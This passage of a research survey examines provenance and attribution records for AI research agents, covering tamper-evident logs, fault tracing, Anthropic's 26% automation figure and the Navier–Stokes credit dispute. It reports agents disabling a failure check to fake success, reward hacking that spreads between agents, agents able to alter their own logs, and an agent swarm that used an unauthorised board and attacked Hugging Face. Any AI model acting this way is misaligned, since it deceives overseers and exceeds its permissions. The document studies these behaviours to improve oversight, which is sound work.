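*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, proposes the simpler solution of labelling each link by its origin. An "instrumented" link comes directly from the software that runs the agent, an "inferred" link comes from a later judgement or test, and a "declared" link is the agent's own report. The survey treats declared links as the weakest. A claim that a result depended on a particular source normally counts as inferred, because a log can't show what would have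 happened without that source.

### Joint and alternative sources

A list of sources doesn't show whether a result needed all of them or whether one would have been enough. Database researchers have a compact notation for this, which builds on *Provenance Semirings* by Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen. Multiplication stands for sources used together and addition for alternatives, as *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) explains.

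Suciu (2026), in *CSE599d*, a set of university course slides, gives a small example. One table lists the facts that cats eat mice ($p$) and rats ($q$), and another lists the facts that mice ($r$) and rats ($t$) can be grey. The origin of the result "cats eat something grey" is

$$p\cdot r+q\cdot t$$

Setting a letter to zero removes the fact it stands for. The result survives the loss of $p$ alone, because cats still eat grey rats, but disappears if $q$ is removed too.

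In MLEvolve's second bird-call hybrid, branches 5 and 3 received joint credit for the image network and pooling method. This notation could clarify that credit. An origin of $b_5\cdot b_3$ would mean that one branch supplied the network and the other the pooling method, while $b_5+b_3$ would mean that each branch had both, so either would have been enough. An ordinary graph would have the same two arrows in both cases.

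Database software can derive these formulas automatically because a query specifies exactly how to combine its inputs. A call to a language model doesn't, so someone would have to compare the programs first. The formula would show only whether the component was still available without a given branch, not how much of the score depended on it.

### Records designed for AI agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover AI agents by adding types for prompts, responses, language models, model calls and the tools an agent uses. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the software then logs the tool's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the language model saves every prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings.

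Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of the available choices, an analysis program scores them, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each choice is an input to the next, so a single error can affect the rest of the print. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back to the exact prompt and response, and forward to later layers.

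The forward search is useful because it gives the engineer a list of steps to check. It doesn't establish that a decision influenced those steps, although Souza and colleagues describe it as showing how a decision influenced later activities. The search follows only the "used" and "was generated by" relations, which by PROV's definition don't establish derivation. The agent may have seen the layer 2 decision while working on layer 3 and ignored it.

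The evaluation consists of five example searches. It didn't measure how much the logging slows the workflow, how much space it takes, or whether it helps engineers find errors faster.

In August 2026, Yin, Du and colleagues argued in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* that logs should be organised around the programs, tables and claims that agents produce, rather than around model calls. A reviewer usually wants to ask about one of these items, and may have to read hundreds of calls to find what produced it. They proposed giving each item a permanent identifier and linking each claim to its evidence and the results of any checks. In one of their examples, a draft reports a value of 87.4, the linked results contain 84.7, and a checking program marks the claim as failed. A reviewer could list every failed claim without reading the whole log.

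For the first bird-call hybrid, "asymmetric loss came from Reference Solution A" and "asymmetric loss improved the score" would be separate claims. Comparing the two programs could support the first, but the second would need an ablation.

The proposal also lists a program's parents separately from the other material in its context, with the rule that "Context references do not imply derivation". MLEvolve's references would therefore go under context until someone confirmed that the new program had inherited something from them. Each score includes the version of the evaluator that produced it, so a later evaluator adds a new result without replacing the old one.

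Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make a similar criticism of PROV-style logs, which show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct. They suggest judging records partly by how much effort it takes to check a claim. Yin and colleagues propose related tests, such as whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with the new records than without them. They haven't run these tests or measured how much extra work it takes to keep the records, so there is still no evidence on whether the benefits justify it.

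### What current systems record

Most teams that build research agents don't publish enough for an outsider to reconstruct a run. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public material for 24 systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They conclude that good recording tools exist but that agents seldom use them in a way that lets outsiders check their claims. These figures cover only public material, and some teams may keep fuller records privately.

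The documentation for Google's commercial version of AlphaEvolve describes a partial record. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the system stores each program's code, scores and parents, along with a model-written summary of the changes of up to 1,000 characters. The documented program fields don't include the inspirations or the full prompt, so a customer could trace a hybrid to its parents but not to the other programs the model saw. Google may keep more internally.

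The documentation also shows how easily a record can omit which model wrote a program. An experiment can use two models, and its settings give each model's share of the calls, but the program fields don't show which one wrote a given program. If a user created an experiment before June 30, 2026 without choosing a model, its settings don't include a model name, so the user would have to work it out from a table of past defaults.

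### A specimen record for the bird-call hybrid

The table below shows what a fuller record of the first bird-call hybrid could look like. The node numbers, record numbers and hashes are invented, and real hashes are much longer. The model, the code change and the model's statements come from the *MLEvolve* paper.

| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New program | Node 214, hash 7c1e | Software log |
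| Primary parent | Node 198, hash a90b | Software log |
| References | Nodes 87, 121 and 160, with their hashes; node 121 appears in the prompt as "Reference Solution A" | Software log |
| Memory items | Records 33 and 58, the nodes they describe, and the search that returned them | Software log |
| Full context | Every prompt and reply for the planner and the coder, in order | Software log |
| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its exact version and settings | Software log |
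| Code change | A new loss function and a new call to it in the training loop | Software log |
| Stated source | Asymmetric loss came from Reference Solution A | Model's claim |
| Stated reason | Models with this loss do better on similar audio tasks | Model's claim |
| Inheritance | Not yet checked | Comparison of nodes 121 and 214 |
| Score | The score, evaluator version, data split and random seed | Software log |
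| Causal contribution | Not tested | Ablation or replay |

The software has to save the link between "Reference Solution A" and node 121 when it builds the prompt. It also needs to save the list of nodes and the prompt's full text, because some systems shorten or summarise a program before showing it to the model, and the list alone wouldn't show what was left out.

Saving every reply from the planner can also narrow down an idea's origin. If the planner's first draft, written before the memory search, included asymmetric loss, the idea didn't come from records 33 or 58. If it appeared only in the revised plan, a reviewer should check those records as well as node 121.

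Software can reliably log that a model's output cites Reference Solution A, but the citation may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning is generated text, which may cite a passage the model didn't use. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may log a cleaned-up explanation that differs from how it made the decision. The record should therefore keep the model's claims in separate fields, even though the software stores them in the same log as everything else.

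To check inheritance, a reviewer would first look for asymmetric loss in node 121. If it wasn't there, the model's statement would be wrong. If it was, a close match in unusual details, such as an odd variable name or a distinctive workaround, would be good evidence of copying. Matching settings would be weaker evidence, because the hybrid's exponents of 4 and 1 are common choices for this loss and the model could have written them without seeing node 121.

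The last row has to distinguish "not tested" from "tested, with no measurable effect". A blank field could mean either, or that someone forgot to fill it in. When someone runs a test, the entry should give the method, baseline, number of runs and spread of the results. For example, it might state that restoring focal loss lowered the average score from 0.81 to 0.79 over five training runs of each version. A replay without node 121 should have its own entry, because it addresses the separate question of whether the model needed that node to generate the new loss function.

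If the record also includes the reward that MLEvolve passed back through the tree, that reward needs its own field. Otherwise, a reader could mistake it for a measure of contribution and conclude that node 121, a reference that received no reward, had contributed nothing.

The record for the second bird-call hybrid would need a separate source entry for each component, because its primary parent is the empty root. If the model named only a branch, as it did for the sound filter, the entry should read "branch 6, node unknown" until someone identifies the node.

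### Storage

Text takes up little space if the system saves repeated material only once. Google Cloud allows up to 100,000 programs in an AlphaEvolve experiment and recommends keeping the user's background documents under 200,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, documents of that length take up 0.8 megabytes. Copying them into 100,000 saved prompts would take 80 gigabytes. Saving them once and putting a 32-byte hash in each prompt's record would take about 4 megabytes.

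The same method works for programs that appear in many prompts. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, already identifies files by their hashes and allows a version to have several parents. Yin and colleagues point out that a team could build its records on Git.

Datasets and trained networks can be far larger than the programs that use them, so a record may have to store only their hashes and locations. A hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate it, so if the team deletes the bird recordings, nobody can rerun the ablation.

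To save effort, Yin and colleagues suggest keeping identifiers and hashes for most items and adding detailed evidence only for selected claims. This makes sense for comparisons and ablations, which a team can run after it knows which program won. It would be risky for prompts, because a system may be unable to reconstruct a prompt it didn't save. The safest approach is to save the code and full context of every node, including weak ones like E in the packing example, and to test only the few that matter.

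### Privacy

A complete record can contain confidential code, personal data or unpublished results, since any of these may appear in a prompt. Yin and colleagues recommend letting a team hide an item's contents while leaving its identifier and links visible. If node 121 contained a company's private code, an outside reviewer could still see that the model had received a program called Reference Solution A and that the company had withheld the code. If the company removed the whole entry, the reviewer couldn't tell a private source from a missing one.

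Hiding the contents also prevents the reviewer from checking whether one program inherited from the other. One solution is to let a trusted third party compare the two programs and publish only the result. An ordinary hash would give little protection to a short text such as a patient number, because anyone can guess the text, calculate its hash and see whether it matches. The system should therefore use a secret key when calculating the hash.

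### Records that agents can edit

An agent that can run commands on the computer that holds its log may be able to change the log, by accident or on purpose. Yin and colleagues recommend a log that only allows new entries, with a hash chain to reveal changes to old ones. Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone changes entry 50, the hashes of that entry and all later entries no longer match.

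An agent that can rewrite the whole file could recalculate all the hashes and hide the change. To prevent this, operators need to regularly copy the latest hash to a place where the agent can't write. Such protection seems rare. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed don't mention digital signatures or any other way to detect tampering.

A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it. If the model gave the wrong source for asymmetric loss, the chain would preserve the mistake. It also can't reveal a step that never reached the log, such as an edit the agent made with a tool that the recording software doesn't cover. A separate program outside the agent's control should therefore write the log and compare the agent's files before and after each step. If the loss function changed but the log contained no matching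 edit, operators would know that a step was missing.

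## What wrong attribution does to oversight of AI research

People may use origin records to withdraw programs that share a fault, retrain an agent that made a mistake, or judge how much of a company's research AI now does. If the record names the wrong source or leaves one out, those decisions can go wrong. There is direct evidence for parts of this problem, but much of it is still inferred.

### Tracing a fault through hybrids

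Suppose a program on a Kaggle task uses information from the test set while training its model. This leak inflates its score, so the search keeps building on the program. A researcher who discovers the leak has to find every later program that inherited it.

Ten later programs descend from the leaking program through primary parents, and eight of them still contain the leaking code. Another 15 are linked to that program only through references, and five of those copied the code.

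| Links followed | Programs to check | Faulty programs found | Faulty programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary parents only | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Primary parents and references | 25 | 13 | 0 |

Following references finds every faulty program, but it also includes 12 sound ones, so someone still has to examine the code. The list can grow quickly in a long run, because when every prompt contains several earlier programs, L may soon be an ancestor of almost every program.

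A search through primary parents would miss a program made by MLEvolve's aggregation step, even if it had copied the leak straight from L, because the primary parent of an aggregated program is the root. Following the reference edges would find it, but would still miss a program that got the leaking method from the shared memory, because using that memory creates no edges.

A leak can also harm programs that had no contact with it. L's inflated score may have pushed a program without the leak out of the population, or drawn the search away from a better branch. Deleting the 13 faulty programs wouldn't undo that. The researchers might have to rerun the search from the point before L appeared.

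All of this is inferred from how the graphs work, not from measuring a real leak. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a lineage helped expose a false success. The system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent seemed to have solved a problem but had disabled the means of detecting that problem, and the recorded history of changes helped the researchers catch this. Each agent in that system has a single parent, so there was only one line of changes to follow. The case is direct evidence that lineage can help, but it doesn't show how many false successes a lineage would miss.

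### Cheating can spread without copied code

Seeing another agent cheat can lead an agent to write its own cheat without copying the original. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular test inputs and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

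Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams produced the records themselves. A problem that makes cheating easy would lead to more cheats in the record and also to more new ones. In other experiments, Vaid wrote the record in advance and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it, which removes this difficulty. The effect was still large:

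| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one persistent cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

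In the first experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat raised the number that cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, but every agent that cheated wrote original code. Someone tracing the fault by comparing files would have found no copied code. They would have needed a log of what each agent had seen to connect the new cheats to the old one.

Even that log has to cover more than the current task. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, although the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record was also empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. An origin record that began with the second problem would omit the accepted cheat, which accounted for most of the difference within a conversation.

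Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Systems such as GoalEvolve store failed ideas so that the search won't repeat them, but showing a rejected cheat to other agents may teach them to cheat. Inspectors still need to keep the cheat, so a sensible compromise would be to store it where only they can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

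The rates vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. About 80% of Vaid's agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

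The experiments are direct evidence that cheating can pass between agents that read one another's work. Extending this finding to searches that merge programs is an inference, but the two settings closely resemble each other, because a model learns much the same thing from a high score in a program database as from an "accepted" label.

### Blaming the wrong agent

When a team of agents fails, an overseer may want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark for this, called Who&When. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The responsible step was the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right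 step only 14.2%.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much since then. Work from 2026 suggests the task is still difficult without running tests. Lu and colleagues' model often mispredicted how a team would perform without certain agents, and Jiang and colleagues' method was less reliable for mild errors than for severe ones.

Better models won't solve every case, because some failures have no single responsible step. Suppose one agent leaks test data into a hybrid and another breaks the code that saves its predictions. Either fault would disqualify the result, so correcting only one wouldn't produce a success, and by Who&When's definition neither step is responsible. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when two branches supply the same idea.

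The fault may also lie outside the agents. In Vaid's team experiment, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. An investigator who looked only at the programs might blame the first agent to cheat and replace it. Vaid traced most of the problem to one sentence in the instructions, which told the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. The two groups differed in other ways too, but replacing one copy of the model with another would have left the main cause in place.

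Naming one agent makes even less sense when hundreds act together. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Gusev and Bernal Neira, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026). A message-by-message log could show which agent proposed the attack and which ones joined later. It might also show that stopping the first agent would have made no difference because others were about to propose the same thing.

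Who&When is direct evidence that automatic methods have identified the wrong agent as the cause of a failure. From this, we infer that operators act on the wrong answer and leave the real fault in place.

### How Anthropic estimated Claude's share of its research

Attribution also affects what the public learns about AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own next version.

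The figure comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from high-level instructions while people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
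2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks in these categories.
4. Separate Claude models judged the level of automation.

By August, more than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, including the 26% that Claude led. None was fully autonomous.

At least about 64% of the work was in the collaborative category, just below the line for work led by AI, so small errors at that line could change the headline figure considerably. Suppose the true total for the two categories is 90%. If the judges wrongly promote one in ten collaborative tasks, the true share led by Claude would be about 19%. If they instead wrongly demote one in ten of the tasks that Claude led, it would be about 29%.

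Using separate Claude models as judges doesn't fully protect against such errors, because models from the same family may misread the evidence in the same way. Having people and other companies' models independently rate a sample of tasks would be a useful check.

The evidence may also be unreliable, because Slack messages and documents show who people thought did the work, and people are often wrong about this. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI often couldn't remember whether they or the AI had produced something. Memory was worst when some steps were human and others involved AI, as in most of the work that Anthropic measured.

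A single task can also have several sources. Suppose an engineer suggests a new loss function, Claude writes 200 versions, and the best one borrows its key idea from a colleague's older experiment. Claude did nearly all the work after the suggestion, so a judge might reasonably conclude that Claude led. But if the borrowed idea produced most of the gain, the result depended heavily on the colleague, whose name may not appear in the task's documents. An origin record would show the borrowing, but the judge would still have to decide how much it mattered.

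The share also depends on whether one counts tasks or hours. If Claude leads three two-hour tasks and a person leads one ten-hour task, Claude leads 75% of the tasks but only 38% of the hours. Neither figure shows who made the most important decisions.

The rise in the share over time is probably more reliable than its level. IT之家 puts the February share at under 1%, while the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) puts the March share at 1%. A constant bias could not easily produce such a steep rise. But the bias may not be constant, because agents that do more of the work may also write more of the documents the judges read.

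Anthropic's figures on computing power involve a similar choice. Soni reports that about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, and that Anthropic counted work that advanced both safety and capability entirely as capability. If such work took up another 10%, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6% to 16%. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of the total, but the safety share also depends on someone's judgment of what each piece of work was for.

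METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on how staff used the models, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The newer method doesn't rely on a small survey, but it replaces people's estimates with a model's reading of their documents.

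The uncertainty remains even with greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers can therefore see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

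One of those conclusions was that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Measuring speed avoids dividing each task between people and AI, but attribution is still needed to determine how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from more staff or computing power.

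Errors in these measures matter because companies use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Informed people can therefore disagree about which side of a threshold a model is on. If the threshold depended on AI's share of the work, an error of a few points in that share could decide such a case, though the review doesn't show that wrong attribution delayed a warning here.

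The 26% figure depends on attribution by definition. It is unknown whether attribution errors have made it too high or too low.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as air and water. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that a smooth outside force can cause a singularity, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. A computer checked the proof. Whether solutions always stay smooth is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

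Others had been working towards the same result. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied singularities under an irregular force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him in a personal capacity, spent about a year extending this programme to smooth forces. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. By mid-August they had computer-checked proofs for two related systems of equations, and they posted the proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. They also reported a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but held it back because they hadn't finished checking it.

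Buckmaster says that OpenAI started its run after word of this progress reached the company. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, which Live Science published in September 2026, Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the unpublished work.

According to the same article, OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the company bases the claim about the prompts on an internal investigation.

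The two accounts partly concern different routes. An idea could have reached the agents through Codex data, or through an employee who heard about the work and chose the problem or the approach. Ruling out the first wouldn't rule out the second. Even if a run began after the news arrived, learning that experts had made progress on the problem may only have persuaded the company to spend computing power on it, without revealing how they had done it.

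Several records could narrow the disagreement:

| Record | What it could help to establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated OpenAI messages about starting the run | Whether news of the work influenced the choice of problem or method | What people discussed without writing it down |
| The agents' opening instructions and files | Whether anyone gave them the method | What the model already knew from training |
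| Codex access logs and the model's training data | Whether Buckmaster's prompts could have reached the model or its developers | Whether someone heard about the work another way |
| The agents' full transcripts | When the key idea first appeared and what the agents had just read | Whether they would have found it without that material |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's dated drafts, prompts and proof files | Which ideas they had, and when | Whether any of those ideas reached OpenAI |

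OpenAI holds most of these records, so an outsider would need access to them to check the company's account. The transcripts would also be hard to search. The run produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words, which would take one person about 760 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute. Software could look for the first use of a distinctive construction, but the agents may have described it in different terms before settling on a name.

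Replaying the run without a particular hint could test whether the model needed it. The replay would have to use the same version of the model, since a newer one might have learned the published proof during training. One success would show that the hint wasn't necessary, but one failure would show little, because the agents might succeed on another attempt. Replays could be expensive. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the original run would have cost a customer between several million and about ten million dollars, and that it cost OpenAI about one million.

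The answer affects more than who gets credit for the mathematics. If the agents found the whole approach themselves, the result is stronger evidence of what AI can do without human guidance than if people had pointed them towards a promising method. If private prompts did influence the run, customers would have reason to worry about what they type into a coding tool. Nobody outside the two parties can yet judge either possibility with confidence.

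The dispute shows directly that people can disagree over where an AI system's result came from even when a computer has checked the result. The claim that better records would settle the dispute is an inference. The Clay Institute has said it will assign credit under its own rules, in a process it calls deliberately unhurried.

### Influence and responsibility

Suppose OpenAI released every record in the table, and the records showed that news of Buckmaster's progress had prompted the run but nobody had passed on the method. People could still disagree about whether the company should have waited, contacted Buckmaster or shared the credit, because those questions depend on the customs of mathematics, which a log doesn't contain.

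Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that provenance records can show where a judgement came from, but not whether anyone understands it and is prepared to defend it. Ye's example is a scientific reviewer who submits criticisms written by a language model. If the reviewer has checked the criticisms and can explain them, the AI's involvement may be harmless. Otherwise, nobody is really answerable for the review, even if the log is complete.

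Imteyaz and colleagues go further, arguing that the necessary information may never have existed. When an idea develops in conversation with an AI, the person may not clearly know which part was their own. They planned a workshop exercise to demonstrate this. Participants would receive a report, its drafts and a log of every AI interaction, then try to work out who had the main idea, whose view won a disagreement, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should answer for an error. Imteyaz and colleagues predicted that participants would find no definitive answers in the log. Because they planned to write the materials themselves, even a result that matched their prediction would be weak evidence about real logs.

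The first three questions in the exercise are about what happened, and a better log could answer at least part of them. The question of who should be held responsible for an error also requires a rule about people's duties, which logging can't provide.

The origin of an idea is also easier to record in an automated search than in an office conversation. Each new program comes from a model call with a definite input and output, so software can save information that would otherwise depend on someone's memory. Imteyaz and colleagues accept that documentation is useful where human and AI contributions can still be separated. The hardest details to recover in a search are likely to be human contributions, such as who suggested the evaluator or decided to ignore a warning.

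People also need to know the facts to assign responsibility fairly. If a hybrid leaks test data, the engineer's responsibility for approving it depends on whether they had access to the leaking code and whether an earlier reviewer had flagged it. Without a record, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the final result. Ye cites Madeleine Elish's term for this, a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

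Ye proposes choosing which decisions need a human owner. At each of these checkpoints, a named person must be able to explain the decision, respond to challenges and correct any mistakes. In an automated search, one person might answer for the evaluator and another for the decision to release the winning program. Neither would need to understand all the losing programs.

This would work only if those approving the work had time to understand it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents research topics that ranged from a narrow question to a whole field. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced so much work that the two researchers estimated they would need months to review it all. IT之家 reports that automatic monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer. Having someone sign off on work that nobody has read would provide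 a person to blame but wouldn't improve oversight. Origin records could help reviewers choose what to read, for example by identifying a component that many later programs share.

Recording more can also make people less honest. Ye describes interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. If researchers expect a log to reduce their credit, they may do the sensitive part of the work in a private tool and paste in the result. The log would then look complete but omit its most important source. Ye therefore recommends letting people disclose AI use without an automatic penalty.

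Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents from different organisations build on one another's work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these agents will need formal systems for assigning credit and tracking liability, because the informal trust between human scientists may not work at the agents' speed. Suppose one laboratory's agent writes a faulty component, a second laboratory's agent merges it into a hybrid, and a third laboratory releases the result. A reliable record could establish each of those steps, but a contract or a court would still have to decide whether the first laboratory should pay for supplying the fault, the second for failing to notice it, or the third for releasing it.
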